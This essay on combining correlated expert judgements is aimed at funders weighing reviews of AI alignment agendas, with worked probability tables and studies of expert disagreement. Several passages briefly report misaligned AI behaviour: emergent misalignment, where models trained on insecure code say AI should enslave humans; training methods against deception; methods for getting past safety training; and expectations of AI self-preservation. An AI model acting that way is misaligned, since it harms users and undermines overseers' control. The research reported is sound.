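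There are good reasons not to extremise by habit. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, notes that the extremising factor is a free choice, so someone can pick the value that would have worked best on past questions and find that it fails on new ones. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) also considers when a forecast should be less extreme than the average. This could be the case if the experts are overconfident or all have the same misleading evidence.

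Assuming too much independence makes combined estimates less accurate. In Kahn's simulations, a rule that treated experts as independent did as well as the full model when the experts were independent, but its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts grew. Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026), in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, found a similar problem in real probability estimates from 85 forecasters on 180 questions. Their model, which allowed for correlation, was more accurate than models that assumed independence, which were overconfident.

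### When the correlations are unknown

A funder who can't estimate ρ precisely can try several values. The table shows the agenda's probability after the 9–3 vote for each value, calculated with the same correction.

| Correlation within groups | Between groups: 0 | Between groups: 0.1 | Between groups: 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75% | 63% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 62% | 55% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 51% | 45% |

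None of these values is close to 95%. The exact correlation matters if the funder requires at least a 50% chance of passing, but not if 40% is enough.

The correlation between groups matters more than the correlation within them, because each reviewer has eight fellow reviewers outside their group and only three inside it. Raising the correlation between groups by 0.1 adds 0.8 to the number by which the panel's size is divided, while the same increase within groups adds 0.3. For funders, finding out what all three groups have in common is therefore at least as important as looking for dependence within each group.

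*One correlation for everyone*

If the experts have a record of past forecasts, the funder could estimate each expert's accuracy and the correlation between each pair, then calculate the best weights. For twelve experts, that means 78 estimates, 12 of accuracy and 66 of correlation. With few past forecasts, the weights are unstable. *Forecast Combination with Multiple Models and Expert Correlations* (Soule, 2019) cites a study of four forecasts of US economic growth in which one expert's weight could change by up to 100 percentage points from one quarter to the next.

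Soule's solution is to estimate each expert's accuracy but assume that every pair of experts has the same correlation, ρ. The choice of ρ still has a large effect on the weights. Suppose one of ten experts has half the error variance of the others. That expert should get 18% of the weight if ρ is 0, 37% if it is 0.3, and 98% if it is 0.7. When all the experts tend to make the same mistakes, the others add little to the most accurate expert's forecast.

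Soule tested a fixed value of 0.3 on forecasts of seven economic indicators in 15 countries. Using data from eight past quarters, this method had a smaller average error than a simple average of the forecasts in 65% of the data series. It was better on only 54% of individual forecasts, so the advantage was modest. It also beat the simple average on a second data set, of students' estimates, but an average of the five most accurate people did slightly better.

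The correlations between the economists' errors were usually much higher than 0.3. The lower value worked because it limited the damage from mistakes about who was most accurate, so it isn't an estimate of how correlated experts are. Soule and two co-authors later developed the method in *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, which includes ways to estimate the common value.

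The method needs several past forecasts with known outcomes from each reviewer, which few reviewers of alignment agendas have. It also ignores which group each reviewer belongs to, because it assumes the same correlation between every pair. If all twelve reviewers are equally accurate, they get equal weight whatever that correlation is, and they would still get equal weight if four more people joined the first group.

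*Planning for the worst case*

*Robust aggregation* is the search for a rule that performs acceptably however the sources are correlated. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017), an early version, compares someone who sees only the experts' forecasts with an imaginary expert who knows all the evidence behind them.

de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, assume that the decision maker knows how reliable each source is but nothing about how the sources are correlated. If there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, they prove that the safest strategy is to use the best source and ignore the rest.

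In their example, half of a group of patients have Covid and half have flu. A treatment has a value of 30 for a Covid patient and −20 for a flu patient. Ninety per cent of Covid patients and half of flu patients have a cough, while half of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients have a fever. Treating everyone with a cough gives an average value of 8.5, and treating everyone without a fever gives 6.5. No rule that combines the symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5, because nobody knows how often they occur together.

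The majority of a three-person panel can be wrong more often than any one of its reviewers. Suppose each reviewer is wrong 35% of the time. If they are independent, the majority is wrong 28% of the time. But suppose instead that whenever any reviewer is wrong, exactly two are, and that each of the three possible pairs is wrong together on 17.5% of agendas. Each reviewer is still wrong 35% of the time, but the majority is wrong 52.5% of the time, so the funder would do better to listen to one reviewer. The correlation ρ between any two reviewers is only 0.23, so even a good estimate of ρ would not rule this out.

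More sources become useful when there are more decisions to make. De Oliveira and colleagues add a second treatment, for flu, with the payoffs reversed. Using one symptom for both decisions guarantees a payoff of 15, while using cough for the Covid treatment and fever for the flu treatment guarantees 17. A funder might likewise rely on one reviewer to decide whether to pay for an agenda's theoretical work and on another to decide about its experiments. With two states, the number of sources needed is at most one less than the number of possible actions, so a funder choosing between no grant, a small grant and a full one would need no more than two reviewers.

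*Is that too cautious?*

For the twelve equally accurate reviewers, this approach would mean following the verdict of just one. If the funder chose that reviewer at random, there would be a one-in-four chance of rejecting an agenda that nine of the twelve recommended. That is a large risk to accept for protection against a pattern of errors that may never occur. The three reviewers in the last example would have to take turns being wrong in pairs and never all be wrong together, which is hard to explain by shared training or reading, since these usually lead people to make the same mistakes.

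Neyman and Roughgarden show how much a funder can gain from a milder assumption, which is roughly that each expert's information adds less once you know what the others know. Someone with all the experts' information could improve on the starting estimate, and Neyman and Roughgarden measure each method by the share of that improvement it guarantees.

| Number of experts | Trust one at random | Average them | Average, then extremise from a known starting point |
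|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 4 | 25% | 41% | 49% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

These are worst-case guarantees, and actual results would usually be better. Averaging still does well compared with trusting one expert, and knowing the starting point helps further.

The assumption can fail when experts have evidence that is useful only in combination. In Neyman and Roughgarden's extreme case, two experts each see one coin flip, and the question is whether the coins landed differently. Each expert can only say 50%, and no method of combining their answers helps. Reviews of an alignment agenda could be a little like this if one reviewer knew that a technique worked only under a certain condition and another knew whether the condition held. The funder would need them to talk, or at least write down their reasons.

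These guarantees also assume that experts report honestly and interpret their own evidence correctly. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists biased experts, and experts who want to influence the result, among the open problems in robust aggregation.

De Oliveira and colleagues assume that the decision maker sets a rule before seeing any evidence, which they think suits guidelines that apply to many cases. A funder with hundreds of applications might want such a rule. A funder who already has a 9–3 vote on a single agenda can instead ask which correlations are plausible for these particular reviewers. If the plausible range is the one in the table of correlations, the cautious answer is 45%, which is lower than 55% but uses all twelve votes.

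## Estimate how correlated the errors are

With the correlations tried so far, the agenda's probability after the 9–3 vote could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. To narrow that range, a funder has to find out how often the reviewers are wrong together, which requires questions with known answers. In fields that have them, experts' errors are often strongly correlated. Alignment has few such questions, and in the closest test so far, the majority of five experts predicted AI research results no better than chance.

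### Why agreement cannot show the error correlation

Suppose many reviewers score many agendas, and each score is the sum of three unrelated parts:

score = truth + shared bias + noise.

Truth is how good the agenda really is. Shared bias is the same for every reviewer but changes from one agenda to the next, as it would if they all overrated agendas with impressive mathematics. Noise is different for each reviewer. If the three parts have variances T, B and N, then

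correlation between two reviewers' scores = (T + B) / (T + B + N)

ρ = B / (B + N)

correlation between the truth and the average of endlessly many reviewers = √(T / (T + B)).

| Variances (T, B, N) | Correlation between scores | ρ | Correlation of the average with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 4 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 4 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The scores agree equally well in all three rows, because truth and shared bias both move the reviewers' scores in the same direction. In the first row, a large enough panel would rank the agendas perfectly. In the second, the correlation between the panel's average and the truth would never exceed 0.71, however many reviewers joined.

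Agreement sets an upper limit on ρ, which in this model can't be higher than the correlation between the scores. Reviewers who agree barely more often than chance, like those in the *TASTE* study, can't be making many of the same mistakes, but they may not know much either.

How often two reviewers' votes agree is not enough to estimate how correlated their errors are. If each reviewer is right with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p)ρ. An agreement rate of 82% could come from reviewers who are right 90% of the time and have uncorrelated errors, or from reviewers who are right 65% of the time and whose errors have a correlation of 0.6.

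If a funder knew that the twelve reviewers were right 65% of the time, they could work out ρ from how often the reviewers agreed. Over many votes, with the assumed correlations of 0.6 within groups and 0.1 between them, two reviewers would agree 82% of the time if they were in the same group and 59% if they were in different groups. But the funder has to check some of the reviewers' answers to learn how often they are right.

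### Cooke's seed questions

*Seed questions* are questions to which the person running the elicitation knows the answer and the experts do not. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) explains how the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical method uses them to weight experts. Each expert answers with ranges instead of single figures. An expert is well calibrated if the true value falls inside their 25% ranges a quarter of the time, and informative if the ranges are narrow. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration is below a cut-off.

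The best seed questions come from the experts' own field and ask about something that has not happened yet, so nobody can have read the answer.

A funder can use the same answers to measure ρ. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, did so for panels run by Delft University of Technology, following a method that Jouini and Clemen had proposed:

1. Take each expert's median, the figure that the expert thinks is as likely to be too high as too low.
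2. Record +1 if the median is above the true value and −1 if it is not.
3. Calculate the correlation between two experts' lists of +1s and −1s.

Eight experts answered 23 seed questions for a study of how radioactive material would spread after a nuclear accident. The first expert's median was too high on four questions. The second expert's was too high on eleven, including all four of those, which gives a correlation of 0.48. The average correlation over all 28 pairs was about 0.55. By the formula for the effective number of experts, the eight were equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts.

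The dependence is easy to see in the raw answers. On eight of the 23 questions, all eight medians were too low. If each expert had erred just as often but independently of the others, we would expect that on fewer than one question.

This measure ignores the size of each error, so it can understate the correlation. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, a correlation of 0.55 between their directions implies a correlation of 0.76 between the errors themselves. Like the formula, the measure also misses any consistent tendency to estimate too high or too low. About 65% of the panel's medians were too low, so the funder should look at the average error as well.

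### How many seed questions a funder needs

Kallen and Cooke tested 26 panels for independence and rejected it in about half. They thought this was less dependence than many people would have expected. But they rejected independence in 12 of the 14 panels with at least 14 seed questions, and in none of the 12 panels with fewer. Many of the panels that passed had probably answered too few questions for the test to detect dependence.

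A second panel, of five investment managers forecasting office rents in Dutch cities, had an average correlation of 0.32, which would make them worth about 2.2 independent experts. This was one of the two larger tests that did not reject independence, so the true correlation could be lower.

The correlation between two particular reviewers' errors is especially hard to estimate. If their errors on twenty questions have a measured correlation of 0.3, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.16 to 0.66. For the twelve reviewers, it makes more sense to estimate two average correlations, one for the 18 pairs within groups and one for the 48 pairs between groups, than 66 separate ones.

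Judging how well calibrated each expert is takes even more data. Williams and colleagues cite one estimate that the classical method probably needs more than ten seed questions to work well, and another that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, which few reviewers would agree to make.

Measuring ρ also may not improve the panel's forecasts. In both of the panels Kallen and Cooke examined, combining the experts' answers with a method that allowed for correlation gave a less well calibrated result than a simple average. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, analysed the whole Delft database and found that including correlations between experts improved forecasts where such correlations existed. Save (2025), in *Decoupled Copula Models*, looked at 47 panels from the Delft data and found that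 most of the improvement came from correcting each expert's systematic errors, such as overconfidence, while modelling dependence added little.

One likely reason for Save's result is that many panels answer fewer than 15 test questions. For eight experts, a funder must estimate eight average errors but 28 correlations, and can estimate the averages much more reliably from a short test. A funder with only a dozen test questions should probably start by checking whether the reviewers as a group are too optimistic.

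### Programs and climate models

Software engineers have run into the same problem with programs. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions give. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. Engineers long used it mostly in safety-critical systems because writing several versions was expensive, but cheap AI-written code has led people to try it again.

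Multiversion programming relies on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, using 27 independently prepared versions of one program. Each version was extremely reliable, but several versions failed together on substantially more tests than independence would predict. Programmers can therefore make mistakes on the same difficult cases even if they have never communicated.

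When errors are rare, even a small correlation makes them much more likely to occur together. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million runs. With a ρ of 0.1, they will fail together about once in 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to a funder who hopes that at least one of several careful reviewers will notice a rare but disastrous flaw.

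Climate models are a closer parallel to a research community, because the groups that build them borrow code and methods from one another. In 2011, Pennell and Reichler compared how well 24 models reproduced the climate of the twentieth century. They estimated that the 24 were worth only about eight independent models, and they found similarities even between models built at different centres. By the formula, an average ρ of about 0.09 is enough to reduce 24 models to the equivalent of eight.

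### Predicting which AI research idea will win

For AI research, the best evidence comes from a study in which experts predicted experimental results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed experts descriptions of two ideas, such as two methods of getting past a model's safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answers came from conference papers. Wen and colleagues recruited five researchers for each of five topics, including alignment. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on their topic. The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction.

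Across 45 pairs of ideas, the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could be from about 35% to 63%. If each expert had been right 65% of the time, like the reviewers in the twelve-reviewer case, and their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 76% of the time. Even if the five had always agreed, so that the majority was also right 65% of the time, it would have had only about a one in fifty chance of scoring this low. So 65% may be too high for reviewers predicting results like these.

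The experts' answers matched their panel's majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts toward it. The difference is too large to be luck, and it is hard to explain by knowledge because the majority did no better than chance. It probably reflects shared error.

Experts matched the majority 75.1% of the time, so any two of them must have agreed on between 55% and 63% of the pairs. If individual experts were right about half the time, we estimate that ρ is between 0.10 and 0.25. The correlations assumed for the 66 pairs among the twelve reviewers average 0.24, near the top of this range but below the figures for the two Delft panels.

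Wen and colleagues identify one bias that may have contributed. Experts often preferred a mathematically complex idea that turned out not to work.

Even the best experts' results don't show that they did better than chance. When Wen and colleagues kept only the most accurate person on each topic, accuracy rose to 60%, but they picked those people using the same questions on which they measured accuracy. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the most accurate of them would be right about 69% of the time on average.

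The outcomes were partly predictable. Wen and colleagues trained an AI model on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching papers. It was right on 64.4% of the experts' pairs and 77% of the full set of 1,585. The experts' pairs seem to have been harder than most, so experts might do better on an ordinary sample.

A funder could draw seed questions from collections like this. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes another large set of comparisons, taken from public leaderboards. The funder would have to exclude any results that reviewers had already read about.

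### How much a larger panel adds

In a study of journal editors, pooling ratings improved accuracy, but by less than if the editors' errors had been independent. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, gave 48 editors and board members of management journals short pitches based on published articles, without the methods, results or names. The editors rated each pitch on a four-tier scale, and a rating counted as correct if it matched the prestige of the journal that published the article. The study also had 174 junior researchers rate pitches in the same way. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

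| Panel | Ratings per pitch | Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of the majority, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors and board members | 3.2 | 36.2% | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers | 21.1 | 31.7% | 40.8% |

If the junior researchers' mistakes had been unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong tiers, a vote among 21 of them would have picked the right tier a little over half the time. The vote was actually right 40.8% of the time, which suggests that they tended to misjudge the same pitches in the same way.

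The funder couldn't have improved the panel by choosing its most senior members. Gong and colleagues found that career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic didn't predict who would be accurate.

The answers in this study are less trustworthy than Wen's because journal prestige depends on expert opinion. If editors overrate a certain kind of idea, journals will publish more of it, and a panel of editors with the same bias will look accurate. "Did this agenda win a grant?" is a poor seed question for the same reason, since it can show whether reviewers agree with an earlier panel but not whether both panels are wrong.

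### Known answers from alignment research

In 2025, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and with three new training datasets, so the finding does not rest on one experiment.

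Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Owain Evans, a team member quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, explained that respondents read a long list of possible results, with the real ones hidden among them, and judged how surprising each would be. Overall, they found the real results highly surprising. After publication, several people said the finding was obvious, which shows why it is important to ask beforehand.

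Hiding the real results in a list is a good way to write seed questions, but this survey can't provide a value for ρ. Evans called it "a little survey" in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and did not say how many people answered. One discovery also can't establish a correlation. Researchers have more reason to run and publicise such a survey when a result has surprised them, so we can't infer from it how often experts are wrong.

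Still, the mistake could have affected many recommendations at once. Dung and Mai list four techniques, including debate, that could fail if training on a narrow task causes widespread bad behaviour. Before 2025, reviewers who favoured different techniques might all have assumed that such training would not cause it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose training methods that would reduce failures such as deception. Each person had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues trained small models with each idea, measured how much of the gap between the original model's scores and perfect scores it closed, and checked that the model had kept its general abilities.

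On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. On all seven, AI agents found a better method than the best human idea.

The scoring was strict, because an idea had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The researchers also had only one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the AI agents' score was the best of roughly 150. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about the value of trying many methods than about whose judgement is better. But it is some evidence that experienced researchers have trouble predicting whether their ideas will work, even when they know which benchmarks will be used to score them.

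Measuring ρ would require several researchers to each forecast the score of every idea. If the twelve reviewers had made these forecasts before Chen and colleagues ran the experiments, the funder would have had 30 seed questions about alignment whose answers don't depend on anyone's opinion.

### From short-run results to an agenda's long-run worth

Experiments like these produce answers within days, but an agenda's worth may depend on whether it works years later on much more capable systems. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that results from short tests can carry over. For all ten failures they studied, the AI agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A funder should therefore prefer seed questions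 whose answers draw on several tests.

Chen and colleagues warn that even good test results are only a proxy for how a model behaves in use. They did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training, and their findings may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, which is the situation debate is meant for.

Seed questions about current models can also miss part of the reviewers' shared bias. The reviewers may share one mistake about which techniques work today and another about whether those techniques will still work on more capable systems. Suppose that on the seed questions, shared bias has a variance of 1 and noise a variance of 4, so ρ is 0.2 and twelve reviewers are worth 3.8 independent ones. If the step to future systems adds another error with a variance of 1, the result depends on who shares it:

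| Additional error about future systems | ρ | Twelve reviewers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 3.8 |
| Different for each reviewer | 0.17 | 4.2 |
| The same for every reviewer | 0.33 | 2.6 |

The funder can't determine which row applies from the seed questions, but might be able to from interviews. If every reviewer's recommendation depends on today's results carrying over, and the reviewers all give the same reason for expecting this, the last row is the safest choice.

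It would also help to ask seed questions about the step itself. Before a team repeats an experiment on a larger model, the funder could ask reviewers whether the result will hold. For debate, reviewers could predict whether the method will make judges more accurate in a new set-up where the debaters know nothing that the judge doesn't. These questions concern systems that people can test safely, but answering them requires the kind of judgement on which the agenda's long-run success depends.

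## Interpret disagreement between groups of experts

A funder should examine the reasons for expert disagreement about an agenda as carefully as the reasons for agreement. Three experts who reject an agenda may have judged it independently or may belong to the same camp. Experts may disagree because of noise in their ratings, different evidence, different starting assumptions or different values, and collecting more ratings helps only with noise.

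### Four kinds of disagreement

| Cause of the split | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The same reviewer gives a different score on a second look | Add reviewers and average their scores |
| Different evidence | One reviewer knows of a result that another has not seen | Have them exchange evidence and rate again |
| Different starting assumptions | They have the same evidence and still disagree | Test the assumption |
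| Different values | They expect the same results but disagree about what those are worth | Report the answers separately |

The funder should first check that the reviewers are answering the same question. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. It makes sense to start with the definitions, since wording caused some of the disagreement in the CaML polls.

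The funder can compare each reviewer's starting and final probabilities to separate different evidence from different assumptions. Suppose one reviewer moves from 30% to 63% and another from 30% to 18%. They started with the same probability, so they have either seen different evidence or read the same evidence differently. The first reviewer's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the second's has a ratio of 0.5. If the two findings are independent, the funder can multiply the ratios and apply the result to the starting 30%, which gives the agenda a probability of 46%.

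Suppose one reviewer moves from 10% to 31% and the other from 50% to 80%. They end up 49 points apart, but both have found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. If it is the same evidence, exchanging it will not change either estimate. They disagree about how often agendas like this one succeed, so the funder should look for data on that success rate.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start with identical probabilities cannot disagree once their current probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that everyone knows these probabilities, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. If reviewers still disagree after a long discussion, at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed. They may have started with different probabilities, failed to convey what they know, or doubted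 one another's judgement.

Reviewers' best guesses don't show how unsure each of them is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collected forecasts about AI from 339 experts. Roughly half of the total variance came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A funder who asks only for best guesses may therefore mistake two unsure reviewers for two who firmly disagree.

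Disagreement about values can look like careless rating. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written replies to messages about mental health. They trained together for 90 minutes and then worked alone. One of their eight scales covered how clearly a reply stated the limits of an AI's role. On this scale, when one psychiatrist gave a reply 4 out of 5, another gave it a 2 in 96% of cases.

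Interviews explained the gap. The stricter psychiatrist wanted the AI to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if it didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. An average of 3 would describe neither standard. More raters would make the average steadier, but its value would still depend on how many raters with each standard the researchers had hired. The study had only three psychiatrists, too few to show how common each standard is.

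### Find the camps in a table of ratings

A *camp* is a group of experts whose judgements are more like one another's than like outsiders'. A funder can look for camps by asking reviewers to rate several agendas. In this invented example, four reviewers have each rated six agendas from 1 to 5.

| Reviewer | Agenda 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
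| B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

At first sight, A seems closest to D, since both are generous, and B seems closest to C, since both are strict. The funder can find the real pattern in four steps:

1. Subtract each reviewer's average from that reviewer's ratings, which removes differences in generosity.
2. Calculate the correlation between the adjusted ratings of each pair.
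3. Group reviewers who correlate more highly with one another than with the rest.
4. Check whether the groups still hold together on agendas that played no part in forming them.

The correlation is 0.75 between A and B and between C and D, and negative for every other pair, so the camps are A with B and C with D. The fourth step is necessary because this method produces groups even from random ratings. With only six agendas, a measured correlation of 0.75 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.97.

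Once the funder knows the camps, it helps to count the vote by camp as well as by head. In the twelve-reviewer case, the vote is 9–3 by head and 2–1 by camp. The count by head depends on how many reviewers the funder happened to invite from each camp. If the funder had invited eight reviewers from the third camp and they had split in the same proportion, 2–6, the vote by head would have been 10–6, but the vote by camp would still have been 2–1.

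The vote by camp doesn't show how united each camp is. If the third camp's lone supporter had voted against the agenda, the vote by camp would still have been 2–1, but the agenda's probability would have been 46% instead of 55%, given the correlations assumed earlier (0.6 within camps and 0.1 between them). The funder should record both counts and note that one member of the opposing camp supported the agenda.

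### What a dissent is worth

A like-minded group's dissents are stronger evidence than its endorsements, as in the earlier example of an agenda's supporters. Suppose the members of such a group endorse 90% of good agendas and 70% of bad ones. An endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and raises the probability that an agenda is good from 30% to only 36%. A dissent has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.3, or 1 to 3, and lowers that probability from 30% to about 13%.

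It takes more than four endorsements to cancel one dissent. If three members endorse an agenda and one dissents, the combined ratio is about 0.71, provided their errors are otherwise unrelated. A 3–1 vote in favour would therefore lower the agenda's probability to 23%.

By the same reasoning, the third group's 3–1 vote against the agenda in the twelve-reviewer case could be evidence for it. If the group's members are ordinary reviewers who judge separately, the vote has a ratio of 0.29. But if they are sceptics who recommend only 30% of good agendas and 10% of bad ones, their three rejections have a combined ratio of 0.47 and the single recommendation has a ratio of 3. Multiplied together, these give 1.4, which is mild evidence in favour of the agenda.

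The funder can't tell from one vote which of these readings is right, but the group's past recommendations would help. If 30% of agendas are good, ordinary reviewers would recommend about 44% of the agendas they see, and the sceptics 16%.

*Dissenters who like to dissent*

Some people may object because they enjoy it, or because they have built a reputation as critics. Suppose a like-minded group includes some contrarians, who reject half of all agendas regardless of quality, and the funder does not know which members are contrarians.

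| Contrarians in the group | Chance of dissent, good agenda | Chance of dissent, bad agenda | A dissent counts against the agenda | Agenda's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 3 to 1 | 13% |
| One in ten | 14% | 32% | 2.3 to 1 | 16% |
| One in five | 18% | 34% | 1.9 to 1 | 18% |
| Half | 30% | 40% | 1.3 to 1 | 24% |

Even a few contrarians in a group make a dissent much weaker evidence, because ordinary members dissent so rarely. The funder can check how often this dissenter has objected before, since an ordinary member would reject about 24% of agendas and a contrarian 50%. But someone who rejects half of all agendas might instead be a demanding judge with good reasons, and the funder can tell which only by comparing the dissenter's judgments with the results of agendas whose outcomes are known.

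An expert's bad record can be useful if the outcomes of past decisions are known. The method in *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* learns from those outcomes and can use the judgments of experts who do worse than chance. If a critic had rejected 60% of good agendas and 30% of bad ones, their next rejection would count 2 to 1 in the agenda's favour.

A funder who looks for a dissenter will probably find one even when the agenda is good. In a like-minded group of forty whose members judged separately, at least one would object to a good agenda about 98.5% of the time, so the existence of a critic is almost no evidence against an agenda. The number of critics is much more informative, since a good agenda would have about four and a bad one about twelve.

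Selection can also make a dissent stronger evidence. If people with mild doubts keep quiet to avoid annoying their colleagues, those who speak up will tend to have serious objections. For example, if members openly opposed only 2% of good agendas and 12% of bad ones, an open dissent would multiply the odds that an agenda is bad by six. Asking dissenters what they stood to lose by objecting can help in judging how much weight to give their dissent.

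### Two clusters of belief about AI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of beliefs. In the first, experts see AI as a controllable tool. Those who thought future AI systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off a system that misbehaved. The second cluster is built around the view that AI is an agent people might not be able to control. It includes the beliefs that advanced systems will develop a drive for self-preservation and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

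Field found the clusters by correlating answers to different statements, which does not show that the experts divide into two camps. Many held beliefs from both clusters. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. To find camps, Field would have had to compare respondents with one another, as in the table of ratings.

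Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. Sixty-three per cent knew at most the name of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field also asked about *scalable oversight*, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Debate is one proposed method for this. Of those who knew the subject well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always just turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the rest.

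Field suggests that experts who are sceptical about AI risk may be unfamiliar with the research more than they disagree with it. If so, the experts have different evidence, and reading the research should bring their views closer together. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then asked for their opinions again. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to show that the reading had any effect. The test was weak because the reading took less than five minutes.

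The link between familiarity and concern could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The link is also fairly weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which explains about 5% of the variation. Much of that could come from a handful of safety researchers. There were probably only seven in that part of the results, because their average answers are all multiples of one seventh. Most of the survey's safety researchers came from the fellowship that supported it, and only about 10% of the people Field invited took part.

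The clusters suggest that a panel reviewer might reject an alignment agenda for a reason unrelated to whether it would work. For example, a reviewer who sees AI as a tool might consider Scientist AI unnecessary because they don't expect ordinary systems to develop goals. The funder should ask reviewers separately whether the research is needed and whether Bengio's predictor would stay free of goals.

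### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Much longer discussions have also failed to resolve disagreements between experts. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report on it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

Eleven of the 22 participants were concerned about AI, including safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The other eleven were sceptics, and nine of these were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Over eight weeks, the participants made forecasts, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other side's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

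| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, final forecast | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI causes the deaths of more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

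An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The two sides moved about five points closer on this question, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. That change was not mainly due to the sceptics, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited how governments and the public were responding to AI.

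Each side could summarise the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the gap. Part of the gap came from definitions and timing, since the groups' answers were much closer when the question covered a wider range of harms over a thousand years. They still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

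The two groups based these forecasts on different starting assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations.

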